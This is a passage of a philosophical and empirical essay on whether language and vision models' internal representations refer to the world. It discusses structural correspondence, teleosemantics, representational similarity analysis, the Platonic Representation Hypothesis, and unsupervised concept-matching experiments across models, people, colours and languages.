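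Williams divides the requirement into two tests. An internal structure passes the first, causal sensitivity, if the relations within it affect what the system does next. Neurons might vary slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to match something in the world, but they would fail this test because no process in the brain responds to the shades. A structure passes the second test, relevance to success, if the system does better at its task because the structure corresponds to one particular thing. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

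Requiring a correspondence to explain something the system achieves answers Newman's objection that structural correspondences are too easy to find. A structure may correspond to countless things, but few of those correspondences meet this requirement.

RSA tests neither condition. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that a system carries, information in a format that it could use, and information that it does use. They place RSA at the middle level because it compares the information in two systems, and the format of that information, without showing what either system does with it. To test causal sensitivity, researchers have to change the internal relations and see whether the output changes. Some experiments on language models have found that it does.

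Frances Egan objects, as Søgaard reports, that the test of relevance to success may not single out one correspondence, because several may help to explain the same success. If we choose among them partly because we prefer simple explanations, then what a system represents depends partly on our preferences. The test still leaves far fewer candidates than Newman's objection does, since any reasonable account excludes the asteroids.

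### Warsaw or Kraków

We can't say whether a correspondence explains success until we know what counts as success. Williams asks us to imagine that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so for a while most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the language model, and it continues to answer "Warsaw". The two obvious descriptions of its task now give opposite verdicts:

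| Answer after the move | As a prediction of what people write next | As a statement of fact |
|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" | right | wrong |
| "Kraków" | wrong | right |

Suppose that inside the model the vectors for Poland and Warsaw are related in the same way as those for France and Paris. Before Poland's capital moved, this structure corresponded both to the real capitals and to the way people wrote about them, but afterwards it corresponds only to the writing. This is not an error if the model's task is to predict text, but if its task is to tell the truth, the structure now misrepresents Poland, which explains the wrong answer.

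Williams follows Shea in holding that a system's history determines its task. A frog snaps at any small black thing that flies past, but the habit persisted because those things were usually flies, which fed the frog. Catching a plastic pellet is therefore a failure, even though the frog did what it always does. In the basic stage of a language model's training, an algorithm adjusts the model according to how well it predicted the next piece of text, whether or not the text was true. By this standard, "Warsaw" is still a success. Many models are then trained further using people's ratings of their answers, which are based partly on truthfulness. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, argues that this stage can give a model the task of getting facts right.

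A model trained only to predict text might still use a structure that corresponds to the real world. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capital and then alter the answer. Williams proposes an experiment to test this. People often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, although the capitals are Canberra and Abuja. Researchers could shift a model's vectors towards the real pairs or towards the commonly mentioned pairs, and see which change improves its performance more. They would measure performance by how well the model predicts text or, if it was also trained to be truthful, by how many true answers it gives.

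Human ratings are a weaker link to the facts than the frog example suggests, because they favour truth only as far as the raters can recognise it. A pellet that looks like a fly still doesn't feed a frog, but a false answer that the raters believe gets the same reward as a true one. If the raters haven't heard about Kraków, they will reward "Warsaw". Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a system can have the function of representing something correctly and still fail often, as when prey animals flee from predators that aren't there. But those animals flee so readily because there are real predators, whereas the raters' mistakes directly strengthen the false answers.

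Søgaard thinks that making reference depend on feedback leads to absurd results. If a model were already so good that the feedback stage changed none of its parameters, the copy that went through the stage would refer to things, while an identical copy that skipped it would not. Externalists already accept that internal duplicates can differ in what they refer to, as the two women on Earth and Twin Earth do. But in Shea's theory, history matters because it explains why a system behaves as it does. Feedback that changed nothing explains very little, so it probably couldn't give the first copy a new task.

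The historical condition is also hard to check. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) distinguish whether a mechanism contributes to success now from whether training kept it because of that contribution. They tested an agent in a simple grid world and a set of pretrained word vectors. In both cases they found evidence that the mechanism contributed now but could not establish why training had kept it.

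### Is the match itself evidence?

So far, causes or use have done the work of fixing reference, and structure has at most helped. Søgaard gives the match a larger role. He argues from the fact that researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary from two sets of word vectors without any translated examples:

1. If language models learned only how words relate to other words, this would be impossible.
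2. Researchers have done it.
3. So language models learn more than how words relate to other words.

The first premise looks false. Matching without labels uses only the relations within each language. If "dog" is related to "cat" and "bark" in English much as "Hund" is related to "Katze" and "bellen" in German, those relations may be enough to pair the words. We would therefore expect matching to succeed even for models that had learned only relations among words, as long as those relations are similar in the two languages.

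Søgaard limits his conclusion to weak reference, a relation between a model's vectors and another representation of the world, such as an image model's vectors. The evidence supports weak reference, but "refer" normally means a relation to the world itself. A perfect dictionary between English and the language of Twin Earth would pair "water" with "water", and an English speaker who relied on it would wrongly call XYZ, the liquid that the Twin Earth word refers to, water.

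Ramidi and Scharp propose an explanation for why the structures match, building on an earlier suggestion by Søgaard. People who describe a hiking trip use words like "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they come across those things together. Photographs of hikes show the same things together. A text model and an image model therefore learn similar patterns, whose common cause is the world as people experience it. On this account, a vector for "dog" is about dogs because dogs played the right causal role in producing the text or pictures the model learned from.

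They also suggest how the octopus could learn what the islanders' words refer to. If it had a camera, it could build vectors from its own pictures, search for a mapping between these and the words, and work out roughly what a coconut looks like without having seen one. But the mapping helps only because the pictures are already about things in front of the camera. The octopus would be using some established referents to find others, as the detective did when introducing the name "Jack the Ripper" with words that already had referents.

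To see whether the common cause or the match fixes reference, we can look at cases that have one without the other:

| Case | Do the structures match? | Do the concepts trace back to the same thing? | Do they refer to the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" on Earth and on Twin Earth | perfectly | no | no |
| A historian's "Peano" and Luke's | poorly | yes | yes |
| A forester's "elm" and a city dweller's | poorly | yes | yes |

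In all three cases, the cause determines reference. Ramidi and Scharp can accept the first case, because their theory requires the right causes as well as the right patterns. The other two suggest that a speaker doesn't need the right patterns at all to refer with names or with words for many kinds of thing.

A match can still be evidence of a common cause. Two large tables of distances are unlikely to agree closely by chance, so their agreement needs an explanation. The common cause may be the world, but Ramidi and Scharp themselves raise the possibility that the methods that produce the vectors push different kinds of data into similar shapes.

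Even when the world causes the match, the match doesn't show which part of the world a concept is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a puzzle from Jerry Fodor to this question. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off a pattern in the brain, so the pattern has several causes in a row. A horse in poor light may set off the same pattern. We want to say that the pattern represents dogs and that the horse caused a mistake, but the pattern correlates just as well with "dog, or horse in poor light". Comparing two systems doesn't settle which of these the pattern represents if both systems respond to horses the same way.

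The same problem arises with diamonds and cubic zirconia. People sometimes mistake zirconia for diamonds, so some of their photographs and sentences about "diamonds" are really about zirconia. A model's concept might cover only diamonds, or it might cover both stones. If both hypotheses predict the same match with human similarity ratings, finding that match gives no reason to prefer either.

### Models that see images and act

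Many models released in 2025 and 2026 take in images as well as text, run searches and programs, and are trained with rewards for actions that have the right result. These changes affect the arguments in different ways.

Unlike the octopus, a model that takes images as input can pick out a coconut from a row of objects. If it is connected to a camera, a coconut can also affect its internal state without anyone having to write about coconuts first. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine a model trained to predict the next few seconds of recordings from implants that capture everything millions of people see, hear and do. It would have far richer data than a language model, but it would still be predicting recordings of other people's contact with the world. The task sets a standard for being wrong about the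 next stretch of recording, but not for being wrong about a dog.

A model with search tools can respond to new facts without retraining. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a model that looked up the Polish government's website could soon answer "Kraków". It would still be reading text, but the move would have caused that text to change, so the answer would depend on where the capital is now and not just on what people wrote before the model's training ended.

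Training on results makes the biggest difference, because it can supply a standard of success that doesn't depend on what people write or believe. Bender and Koller treat a program's meaning as the relation between its inputs and outputs. They imagine a model trained on vast amounts of Java code without a compiler or any examples of what the programs do. A model that runs its own programs during training, and earns a reward when the output is correct, gets what that imagined model lacked. On Williams's account, its task then concerns what programs do as well as how programmers usually write them.

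Landau and Keren support this with Shea's answer to another thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living person. According to Shea, the copy's internal states have no settled content at first, because nothing in its history has given them a function. They can acquire content once the copy starts to act, get feedback and keep the habits that work. A language model also has no evolutionary history, but it can have this kind of history of action and feedback.

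Such training ties an internal state only to differences that affect the reward. If a programming task has ten tests, a program that works in general gets the same reward as one that gives the right output only in those ten cases. Suppose a company trains a robot to pick out diamonds and rewards it whenever a customer accepts the stone. Zirconia good enough to fool customers will bring the same reward as diamond. The company could instead base the reward on a heat probe, since diamond conducts heat far better than zirconia, but moissanite, another imitation, conducts heat well enough to pass many such probes. The robot's word "diamond", which it learned from people, might still refer only to diamonds, while the internal state that guides its arm responds to moissanite too.

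## Measured similarity between models and people

A robot whose internal state for "diamond" also responds to moissanite could still do well in tests that compare AI models with people, because these tests average over many concepts. Most of them use representational similarity analysis (RSA) or count how often a model makes the same choices as people. An early example, a 2021 paper on colour words by Abdou and colleagues, asked whether models that learn only from text capture how colours look. Linhardt and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that such models partly match human data. Later studies cover far more concepts and show more clearly where the match is good and where it fails.

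### Objects and words

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two AI models an odd-one-out task that people had already done. About 12,000 participants had made 4.7 million choices, each time picking the odd one out of three photographs from a set covering 1,854 objects. Du and colleagues gave the same triples to GPT-3.5, as names and short descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision, as photographs. Both models are now several generations old. For each system, Du and colleagues then fitted 66 numbers to every object, as Hebart and colleagues had done with earlier human choices. Each number is the object's value on one dimension, and most dimensions had a simple interpretation, such as being food or being an animal.

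Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. People had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things that the models lacked. The models had separate dimensions for vegetables, livestock and headwear, which people tended to merge into broader groups. Part of this difference comes from the task, because GPT-3.5 never saw the photographs. But Gemini saw them and still had no dimensions for particular colours.

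Du and colleagues also report correlations of 0.71 for GPT-3.5, 0.85 for Gemini and 0.90 for people. Each correlation compares a system's fitted numbers with that same system's choices, so the models' correlations don't measure agreement with human judgement.

When judging words, models can agree with the majority of people about as often as the average person does. Linhardt and colleagues tested 32 language models on word triples that 1,322 people had judged. At their best layers, the instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests) agreed with the majority 77% to 82% of the time, compared with 82% for the average person. Size made little difference, and a model with only 450 million parameters did as well as any.

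The models were worse at predicting how divided people were. For each triple, Linhardt and colleagues compared the model's two distances to measure how clearly they favoured one answer. This measure correlated below 0.4 with agreement among the human raters. The distances therefore usually predict the majority's answer but are a poor guide to whether the majority was narrow.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, broke the comparison down by kind of property. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 properties, using the instructions that human raters had received. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less well than people agree with one another:

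| Kind of property | Example | Comparisons | No sign that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to senses or movement | how exciting a flower is | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | how much we experience a flower by smell | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | how much we experience a flower by moving the torso | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six successes in the last two rows. GPT-4 and one other model were trained on images as well as text, and these two matched people better on properties related to vision. When measured with RSA, the match was again closest for properties not tied to the senses or movement.

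A person born without a sense of smell can still use the word "flower" to refer to flowers, so a model's poor match with people on smell doesn't mean that its word "flower" refers to something else.

### What vision models have in common

A similarity matrix combines many properties, so two systems can match on some and differ on others. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, separated these properties for 162 vision models. They gave each model 22,248 photographs of the same 1,854 objects, computed its similarity matrix and split the matrix into 50 dimensions. They then scored each of the 8,100 dimensions by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match in every model. The highest score was 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model typically gave 0.84, so even the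 most widely shared dimensions varied from model to model.

People then looked at the photographs that scored highest on a dimension and tried to say what they had in common. They found no common theme for 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared ones. Most of the widely shared dimensions were about the kind of object shown, such as animals or food. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions correctly predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices on average, against 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

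The dimensions found in only one model still contributed just as much to its similarity matrix. When researchers correlate the whole matrix with a human one, they average over a part that resembles human judgement and a part that mostly makes no sense to people. An earlier comparison, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), found that several vision networks also relied more than people do on how things look.

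Mahner and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy nor its type of network explained how many widely shared dimensions it had. They suggest that these dimensions reflect the visual world itself. But they point out that their models were mostly built for tasks that people find useful, and their photographs showed everyday objects. The agreement could therefore come partly from what people chose to photograph and label.

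### Who did what to whom

The match between models and people is weaker when sentences use the same words to describe different events. Researchers scanned the brains of 30 people as they read 108 sentences, and asked about 500 others to rate how similar pairs of the sentences were. Each of the six sets of 18 sentences used much the same vocabulary, but some sentences within a set swapped the roles, for example by having the director do something to the cameraman instead of the reverse.

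The researchers compared these data with three ways of measuring the similarity of two sentences. The simplest averages the vectors of the words and ignores their order. Another uses vectors from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A hybrid method compares the sentences role by role, so that it matches the person who acts in one sentence with the person who acts in the other. For pairs within a set, the correlations were:

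| Method | With activity in the brain's language areas | With people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Transformers | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Role by role | 0.07 | 0.70 |

Over all 5,778 pairs, the three methods matched the brain data about equally well, because 84% of the pairs combine sentences from different sets, which any method can tell apart by their vocabulary. The methods differed in how well they matched the brain data only on the remaining 16%.

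The ratings are easier to interpret than the brain scans, because scans are noisy and even the best method reached only 0.07. The transformers matched the ratings fairly well overall but treated sentences with swapped roles as more alike than people did. "The AI obeys people" and "people obey the AI" are an example of such a pair. Language models can usually identify who did what to whom when asked, so they have this information, but it affects their distances less than it affects people's ratings.

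*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changes of logical scope reduced agreement between language models the most. An example is changing "not everyone left" to "everyone did not leave", when the second is read as meaning that everyone stayed.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or other data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, models become similar to each other because they learn about the same world, and they could become similar to people for the same reason.

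The best-known evidence compares vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, researchers list the ten closest pictures in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. They then count how many of those captions belong to the listed pictures. Huh and colleagues found more overlap for more capable language models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reported an overlap of 13.5% for one pair of models, or between one and two matches out of ten. Chance would give about 1%, so the two models have something in common, although most of the listed items differ.

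Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with a model's size even when the models share nothing. One cause is vector length. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares two whole tables of similarities, and its standard version averages above zero for unrelated vectors. If two models assign *d* random numbers to each of *n* items, their expected score is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 for vectors of 1,024 entries and 0.8 for 4,096. Real vectors are less random than this, but the bias still grows with their length. The other cause is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their best score is more likely to be high by chance.

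The correction works as follows:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and recompute the score, including the choice of the best pair of layers.
2. Repeat this a few hundred times, and find the level *c* that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
3. Replace the real score *s* with (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or with zero if *s* is below *c*.

For example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if *c* is 0.5. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap in neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances or the overall arrangement.

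*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Counting neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. For 1,024 items the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. After the same correction, all 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance would explain, and agreement generally rose with the models' capability.

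You et al. then required the distances to agree as well. They weighted each shared link by exp(−|ln *D* − ln *D*′|/*t*), where *D* and *D*′ are the link's lengths in the two models after rescaling. A smaller *t* makes the rule stricter. With *t* = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other gets a weight of 0.39. At this setting, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for the tree. Any stricter rule lowers the score, so the fall alone proves little. It is more informative that scores rose less steeply with capability as the rule became stricter.

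However, much of the tree reflects local structure. If no two distances are equal, the tree includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. Two models with mostly the same nearest neighbours will therefore share much of the tree, which helps explain the correlation of 0.97 between the two measures. The evidence that distances match less well than neighbours is stronger, because Gröger and colleagues also found this.

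Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be the only other car. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures, which include closer matches. A vision model's closest match may then be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. The overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%.

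*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the set's size causes at least part of this fall, because the ten nearest items out of 15 million form a much smaller neighbourhood than the ten nearest out of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead, the overlap did stay stable. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger sets. So models of the same kind agree about fine detail, while vision and language models agree mainly about broad categories.

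Researchers also disagree about whether better language models are still more similar to vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off for recent models when they measured capability by tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) found that the answer depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a general-knowledge score and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions, but 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 when the researchers shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. Mathematical skill was not significantly related to similarity. With the better captions, vision and language models shared just over 30% of their neighbours, compared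 with about 50% for two models of the same kind.

A weaker form of the hypothesis therefore holds. Models that learn from different kinds of data come to group things in similar ways, but their groupings match less closely as the distinctions become finer. The difference between diamond and cubic zirconia is the kind of fine distinction on which the groupings match least.

### How a high score can mislead

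Suppose a model represents only one thing about each word, which is whether it is concrete or abstract. We compare it with people on "hammer", "apple", "justice" and "mercy":

| Pair | People's distance | Model's distance |
|---|---|---|
| hammer–apple | 6 | 0 |
| justice–mercy | 3 | 0 |
| each of the four mixed pairs | 9 | 3 |

The correlation is 0.93, even though the model can't distinguish a hammer from an apple. The words form two clear clusters, so any property that separates the clusters will produce a high score. Word frequency can also produce a high score. In a list that mixes "fork" and "chair" with "sextant" and "astrolabe", people group the last two because both are instruments for navigation or astronomy, while a model might group them because both words are rare.

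Researchers can measure such a property separately and remove its effect statistically. The researchers who scanned people reading sentences had to do this for sentence length, because two long sentences tended to produce similar brain activity whatever they meant. Researchers can also choose items that vary in many ways. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) selected 128 objects that varied in familiarity, size, whether they were artificial and whether they were alive. Such a set is better than two clusters, but a model that captured only those four properties might still score well.

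Researchers can also check how much of a match comes from a few broad contrasts. Koepke and colleagues reduced the vectors of vision and language models to their strongest patterns of variation. With only three patterns, the RSA correlation was 0.75. When they restored the remaining patterns, it fell to 0.55. Each model arranged the finer detail consistently, so the detail was not just noise, but the two kinds of model arranged it differently.

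The result also depends on how researchers get a similarity matrix out of a model. Du and colleagues tried two methods on Qwen2-VL, a model that takes images and text. When they asked it for odd-one-out choices among 48 objects, the resulting matrix correlated with the human one at 0.70. When they measured distances between its internal vectors for the images, the correlation was 0.42. The model's two matrices correlated with each other at only 0.38. A claim that the model's similarity structure matches ours is therefore incomplete unless researchers specify which structure they mean.

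Some studies adjust a model's vectors to fit human data before scoring them. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) did this with the odd-one-out choices for the 1,854 objects. Before the adjustment, the similarity matrices of different vision models typically correlated with each other at 0.2 to 0.5. Afterwards they were much more alike. So a high score after fitting shows that the vectors contain enough information to build a human-like structure, but not that they had that structure before fitting. Predictions of brain activity also rely on fitting. According to *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), vision models with random weights sometimes predict brain responses about as accurately as trained ones. A random network hasn't learned anything about objects, so accurate prediction alone isn't evidence that a model has.

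### From shared organisation to reference

If a model matches people's similarity judgements about as well as people match each other's, both within and between categories, it organises the tested items much as people do. We can then use it to predict, for instance, which of two new objects people will find more like a third.

A high overall score is very weak evidence about any single concept. Each of the 1,854 objects appears in 1,853 of the 1.7 million pairs, or about 0.1%. An overall correlation of 0.80 would stay at about 0.80 even if the model's concept of a diamond were actually about something unrelated, such as canoes. Researchers can catch an error this large by correlating each object's distances separately, but they would probably not catch a concept that covers both diamonds and zirconia.

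The correlation also doesn't show which object a response is about, since that comes from the experimenters' labels. Those labels would have linked GPT-3.5's answer about an almond to almonds just as firmly if the correlation had been low.

Landau and Keren connect the findings of Gröger and colleagues with the puzzle about an internal state that responds both to dogs and to horses in poor light. They suggest that larger models may look more similar simply because they offer more opportunities for accidental matches. The shuffling test deals with accidental matches, but it doesn't solve the puzzle, because a match that comes from a shared mistake isn't accidental. To find out whether the model's state represents only dogs, we would at least have to test it on animals in poor light that we already knew were horses.

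## Experiments that match concepts without labels

When researchers correlate two similarity matrices, they use labels to pair the rows. They can instead hide the labels, have a program search for the matching that makes the distances agree best, and then use the labels only to count the correct pairs. Success on this test is stronger evidence than a high correlation, because the program found the correspondence and could have found a different one. A random matching of *n* items gets one pair right on average, so chance accuracy is 10% for ten items and about 1% for 93.

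### Two simulated minds

An early test used invented concepts. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, wanted to answer Jerry Fodor's claim that similarity can't explain how two people's concepts correspond unless the people already share some concepts exactly. They represented one mind as a set of random points on a plane, and made a second mind by copying the points and shifting each one slightly. Their program, ABSURDIST, received only the distances within each mind. It works as follows:

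1. For every possible pair of a concept in one mind and a concept in the other, the program keeps a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly it favours the pair. All the numbers start near 0.5.
2. It raises the number for a pair whose distances to other concepts agree. Suppose "mushroom" is as far from "tree" in one mind as a candidate concept is from some third concept in the other. This counts in the candidate's favour, and it counts for more if the program already favours matching "tree" with the third concept.
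3. It lowers the number for a pair if it also favours a rival pair that includes one of the same concepts.
4. It repeats these adjustments 4,000 times and accepts every pair that ends above 0.55.

When the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.3% of the plane's width, ABSURDIST matched all 15 concepts correctly in 92% of runs. A random matching would be fully correct about once in 1.3 trillion tries. With five concepts, ABSURDIST matched them all in 74% of runs, and with three, in fewer than half. With so little noise, checking all six possible matchings of three points would almost always find the right one, so most of the three-concept failures came from the program rather than a lack of information. ABSURDIST could also find a group of three concepts inside a set of seven and leave the other four unmatched, which standard Gromov-Wasserstein matching can't do.

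These two minds were nearly identical, though, and real people differ by far more than 0.3%. The simulations show that relations alone can be enough to match concepts, but not that they are enough for people.

Goldstone and Rogosky also let the program use external links, which are any evidence about a pair from outside the two sets of distances, such as a shared label or the same object setting off both concepts. They found that internal relations and external links strengthened each other. *Making Comparisons*, a page from Goldstone's laboratory at Indiana University, describes the improvement in translation as dramatic. The plain square of four colours shows why a few links can help so much. The distances alone allow eight perfect matchings. Knowing that red goes with red leaves two, and also knowing that yellow goes with yellow leaves only the right one.

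Goldstone and Rogosky claim only that the program can show that Joan's concept of a mushroom corresponds to John's, not which things in the world either concept corresponds to.

### Words, pictures and sounds

Roads and Love's word vectors came from web pages containing 840 billion tokens (words and other pieces of text), their picture vectors from about 9 million labelled photographs, and their sound vectors from about 2 million labelled audio clips. For pictures and sounds, they counted how often labels occurred together, so two objects had similar vectors if they often appeared in the same photographs. The text and picture sets had 434 concepts in common.

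They found that more accurate matchings tended to score higher, especially in large sets. They also calculated the share of sampled wrong matchings that scored below the right one. For ten concepts, the share was only 0.50, so half of the wrong matchings scored higher than the right one. It rose to 0.61 when they required words, pictures and sounds all to agree. Choosing words that children learn early raised the share from 0.53 to 0.65 for the smallest sets. With 59 concepts, the share was already about 0.95, and adding sounds made almost no difference.

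Roads and Love showed that the right matching usually scores well, but they didn't search for it, so their result is weaker than one that finds the matching. Their picture vectors also depended on labels that people or programs had attached to the photographs, so the text and picture systems were not fully separate. When they repeated part of the analysis with vectors computed from pixels alone, the right matching still scored better than most wrong ones.

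A few known pairs make the search much easier. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment by Aho and colleagues in which a program started with the correct word-picture pairs for a small set of concepts. It then received two new words and two new pictures, and chose the pairing in which the new words' similarities to the known words best matched the new pictures' similarities to the known pictures. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and 90% with 83. Chance is 50%, because there are two possible pairings. The program did better when it learned the known concepts in the order children do than in a random order.

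People may do something similar. Aho, Love and Roads, in *Systems alignment in concept learning*, contrast this kind of learning with the usual view, in which a parent points at a dog and says "dog". According to ICLR's conference talk abstract *Aligning to learn*, children appear to line up what they see with what they hear when they learn the names of objects, and adults do so even when it doesn't help them. But children have also often seen people point at objects and name them.

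Schnaus and colleagues checked all 3.6 million ways to match ten categories of object between a vision model and a language model, with no known pairs. They represented each category in the vision model by averaging its vectors for many photographs, and in the language model by averaging its vectors for several short descriptions. They tested 32 vision models and 27 language models, and most vision models beat the 10% accuracy expected by chance. DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, did best. Its matchings were up to 80% correct with one language model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and up to 100% correct with another on CINIC-10, which has the same ten categories but different photographs.

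A score of 80% on ten categories means that the program got eight right and swapped the other two. The score depends heavily on how researchers measure agreement. In its supplement, *It's a (Blind) Match!* compares three measures on CIFAR-10 using the same pair of models. Accuracy averaged 72% with the Gromov-Wasserstein score, 42% with centred kernel alignment, and 30.5% with the overlap between nearest neighbours. The overlap measure, the least accurate of the three, is the one used in the best-known evidence that vision and language models converge.

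To match larger sets, Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairing to find groups of categories that vision and language models arrange most alike, then hid the pairing and ran the search. The search matched many groups of fewer than 40 categories accurately, but accuracy fell as the groups grew. This shows that some sets of concepts can be matched without labels, although this way of choosing them requires the true pairing.

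They also built an image classifier without using labelled pictures. A program sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters by their vectors, and the search then matched the clusters with the ten category names. The best combination of models correctly named 51.1% of the photographs, and the worst 26.8%. Both figures are well above the 10% expected by chance but well below what ordinary classifiers achieve. Errors can arise both in the clustering, which may mix cats with dogs, and in the matching, which may give a cluster the wrong name.

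### Ninety-three colours

Colours are a hard test because they differ in only about three ways. Philosophers have also long asked whether your experience of red could be like my experience of green, even though we both call ripe tomatoes red.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried to answer the question in their title, *Is my "red" your "red"?*, using similarity ratings of 93 colours. The ratings came from the 426 people with typical colour vision mentioned earlier and 257 people who said they were colour-blind, which the team checked with an online test. Most of the second group probably had trouble telling red from green. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 colour pairs, so the team pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and matched one pool with another. For each comparison, they matched 20 random pairs of pools, running 200 Gromov-Wasserstein searches per pair.

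Between two pools of people with typical vision, the search matched 51% of colours correctly on average, against a chance level of 1.1%. The correct match was among its top five candidates for 94% of colours, so most of the errors were probably between neighbouring shades. The search matched 57% of colours correctly between two pools of colour-blind people, but only 3.8% between a colour-blind pool and one with typical vision. In one such mixed pair, the two similarity matrices still had a correlation of 0.66. Kawakita and colleagues think the match failed because reds and greens are close together in colour-blind people's similarity structure and far apart in that of people with typical vision.

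The same team compared people with AI models in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old, rated every pair of the 93 colours. They received each colour as a HEX code, a string of six characters that specifies amounts of red, green and blue. For comparison, the study also took distances straight from two standard ways of describing colours with numbers: RGB, which uses those same three amounts, and LAB, which is meant to reflect differences people can see. The results for people with typical vision were:

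| Compared with people with typical vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

The correlations of GPT-4 and LAB differ by only 0.06, but GPT-4 matches almost completely and LAB hardly at all. GPT-3.5 matches better than LAB despite having a lower correlation. Kawakita and colleagues also ran simulations in which every pair of structures had a correlation of about 0.7, and the matching ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance. A correlation of this size is therefore weak evidence that two structures agree item by item.

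GPT-4 matched people better than people matched each other, but this doesn't mean that its colour judgements are more human than people's, because the two comparisons used different amounts of data. The comparison with GPT-4 used all 426 people, who gave up to about 16 ratings for each pair of colours. The comparison between people used pools of 128, which gave at most about five ratings per pair, so the distances contained more noise. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each, and they haven't done it yet.

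The poor result for RGB shows that GPT-4 wasn't just comparing the amounts of red, green and blue in the codes. A version of GPT-4 that takes images matched people almost as well when shown coloured patches.

A poor match doesn't show that people refer to different things. The forester and the city dweller both refer to elms when they say "elm", and someone who confuses red with green is still asking about red when he asks whether a tomato is red yet.

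### Words in two languages

Researchers have also used vector spaces to translate words without a dictionary. The usual method is to find a rotation that aligns one language's word vectors with another's, then translate each word as its nearest neighbour in the other language. The best-known early example is *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* by Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018). Their method chose the right Spanish word from a vocabulary of 200,000 for about 82% of English test words, which is far above chance. For English into Chinese, it was right about a third of the time.

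When Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić tested the method on English paired with Estonian, Finnish or Greek in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), accuracy was close to zero. Estonian and Finnish express much of their grammar through word endings, so one English word corresponds to many forms. Translation also failed when the texts in the two languages came from different fields, even for language pairs that otherwise worked. When the researchers gave the program a starting list of words spelled the same in both languages, such as names and numbers, accuracy for the three difficult languages rose to roughly 30% or 40%. The similarity structures therefore had enough in common for a partial translation, but the program had not found it without the list.

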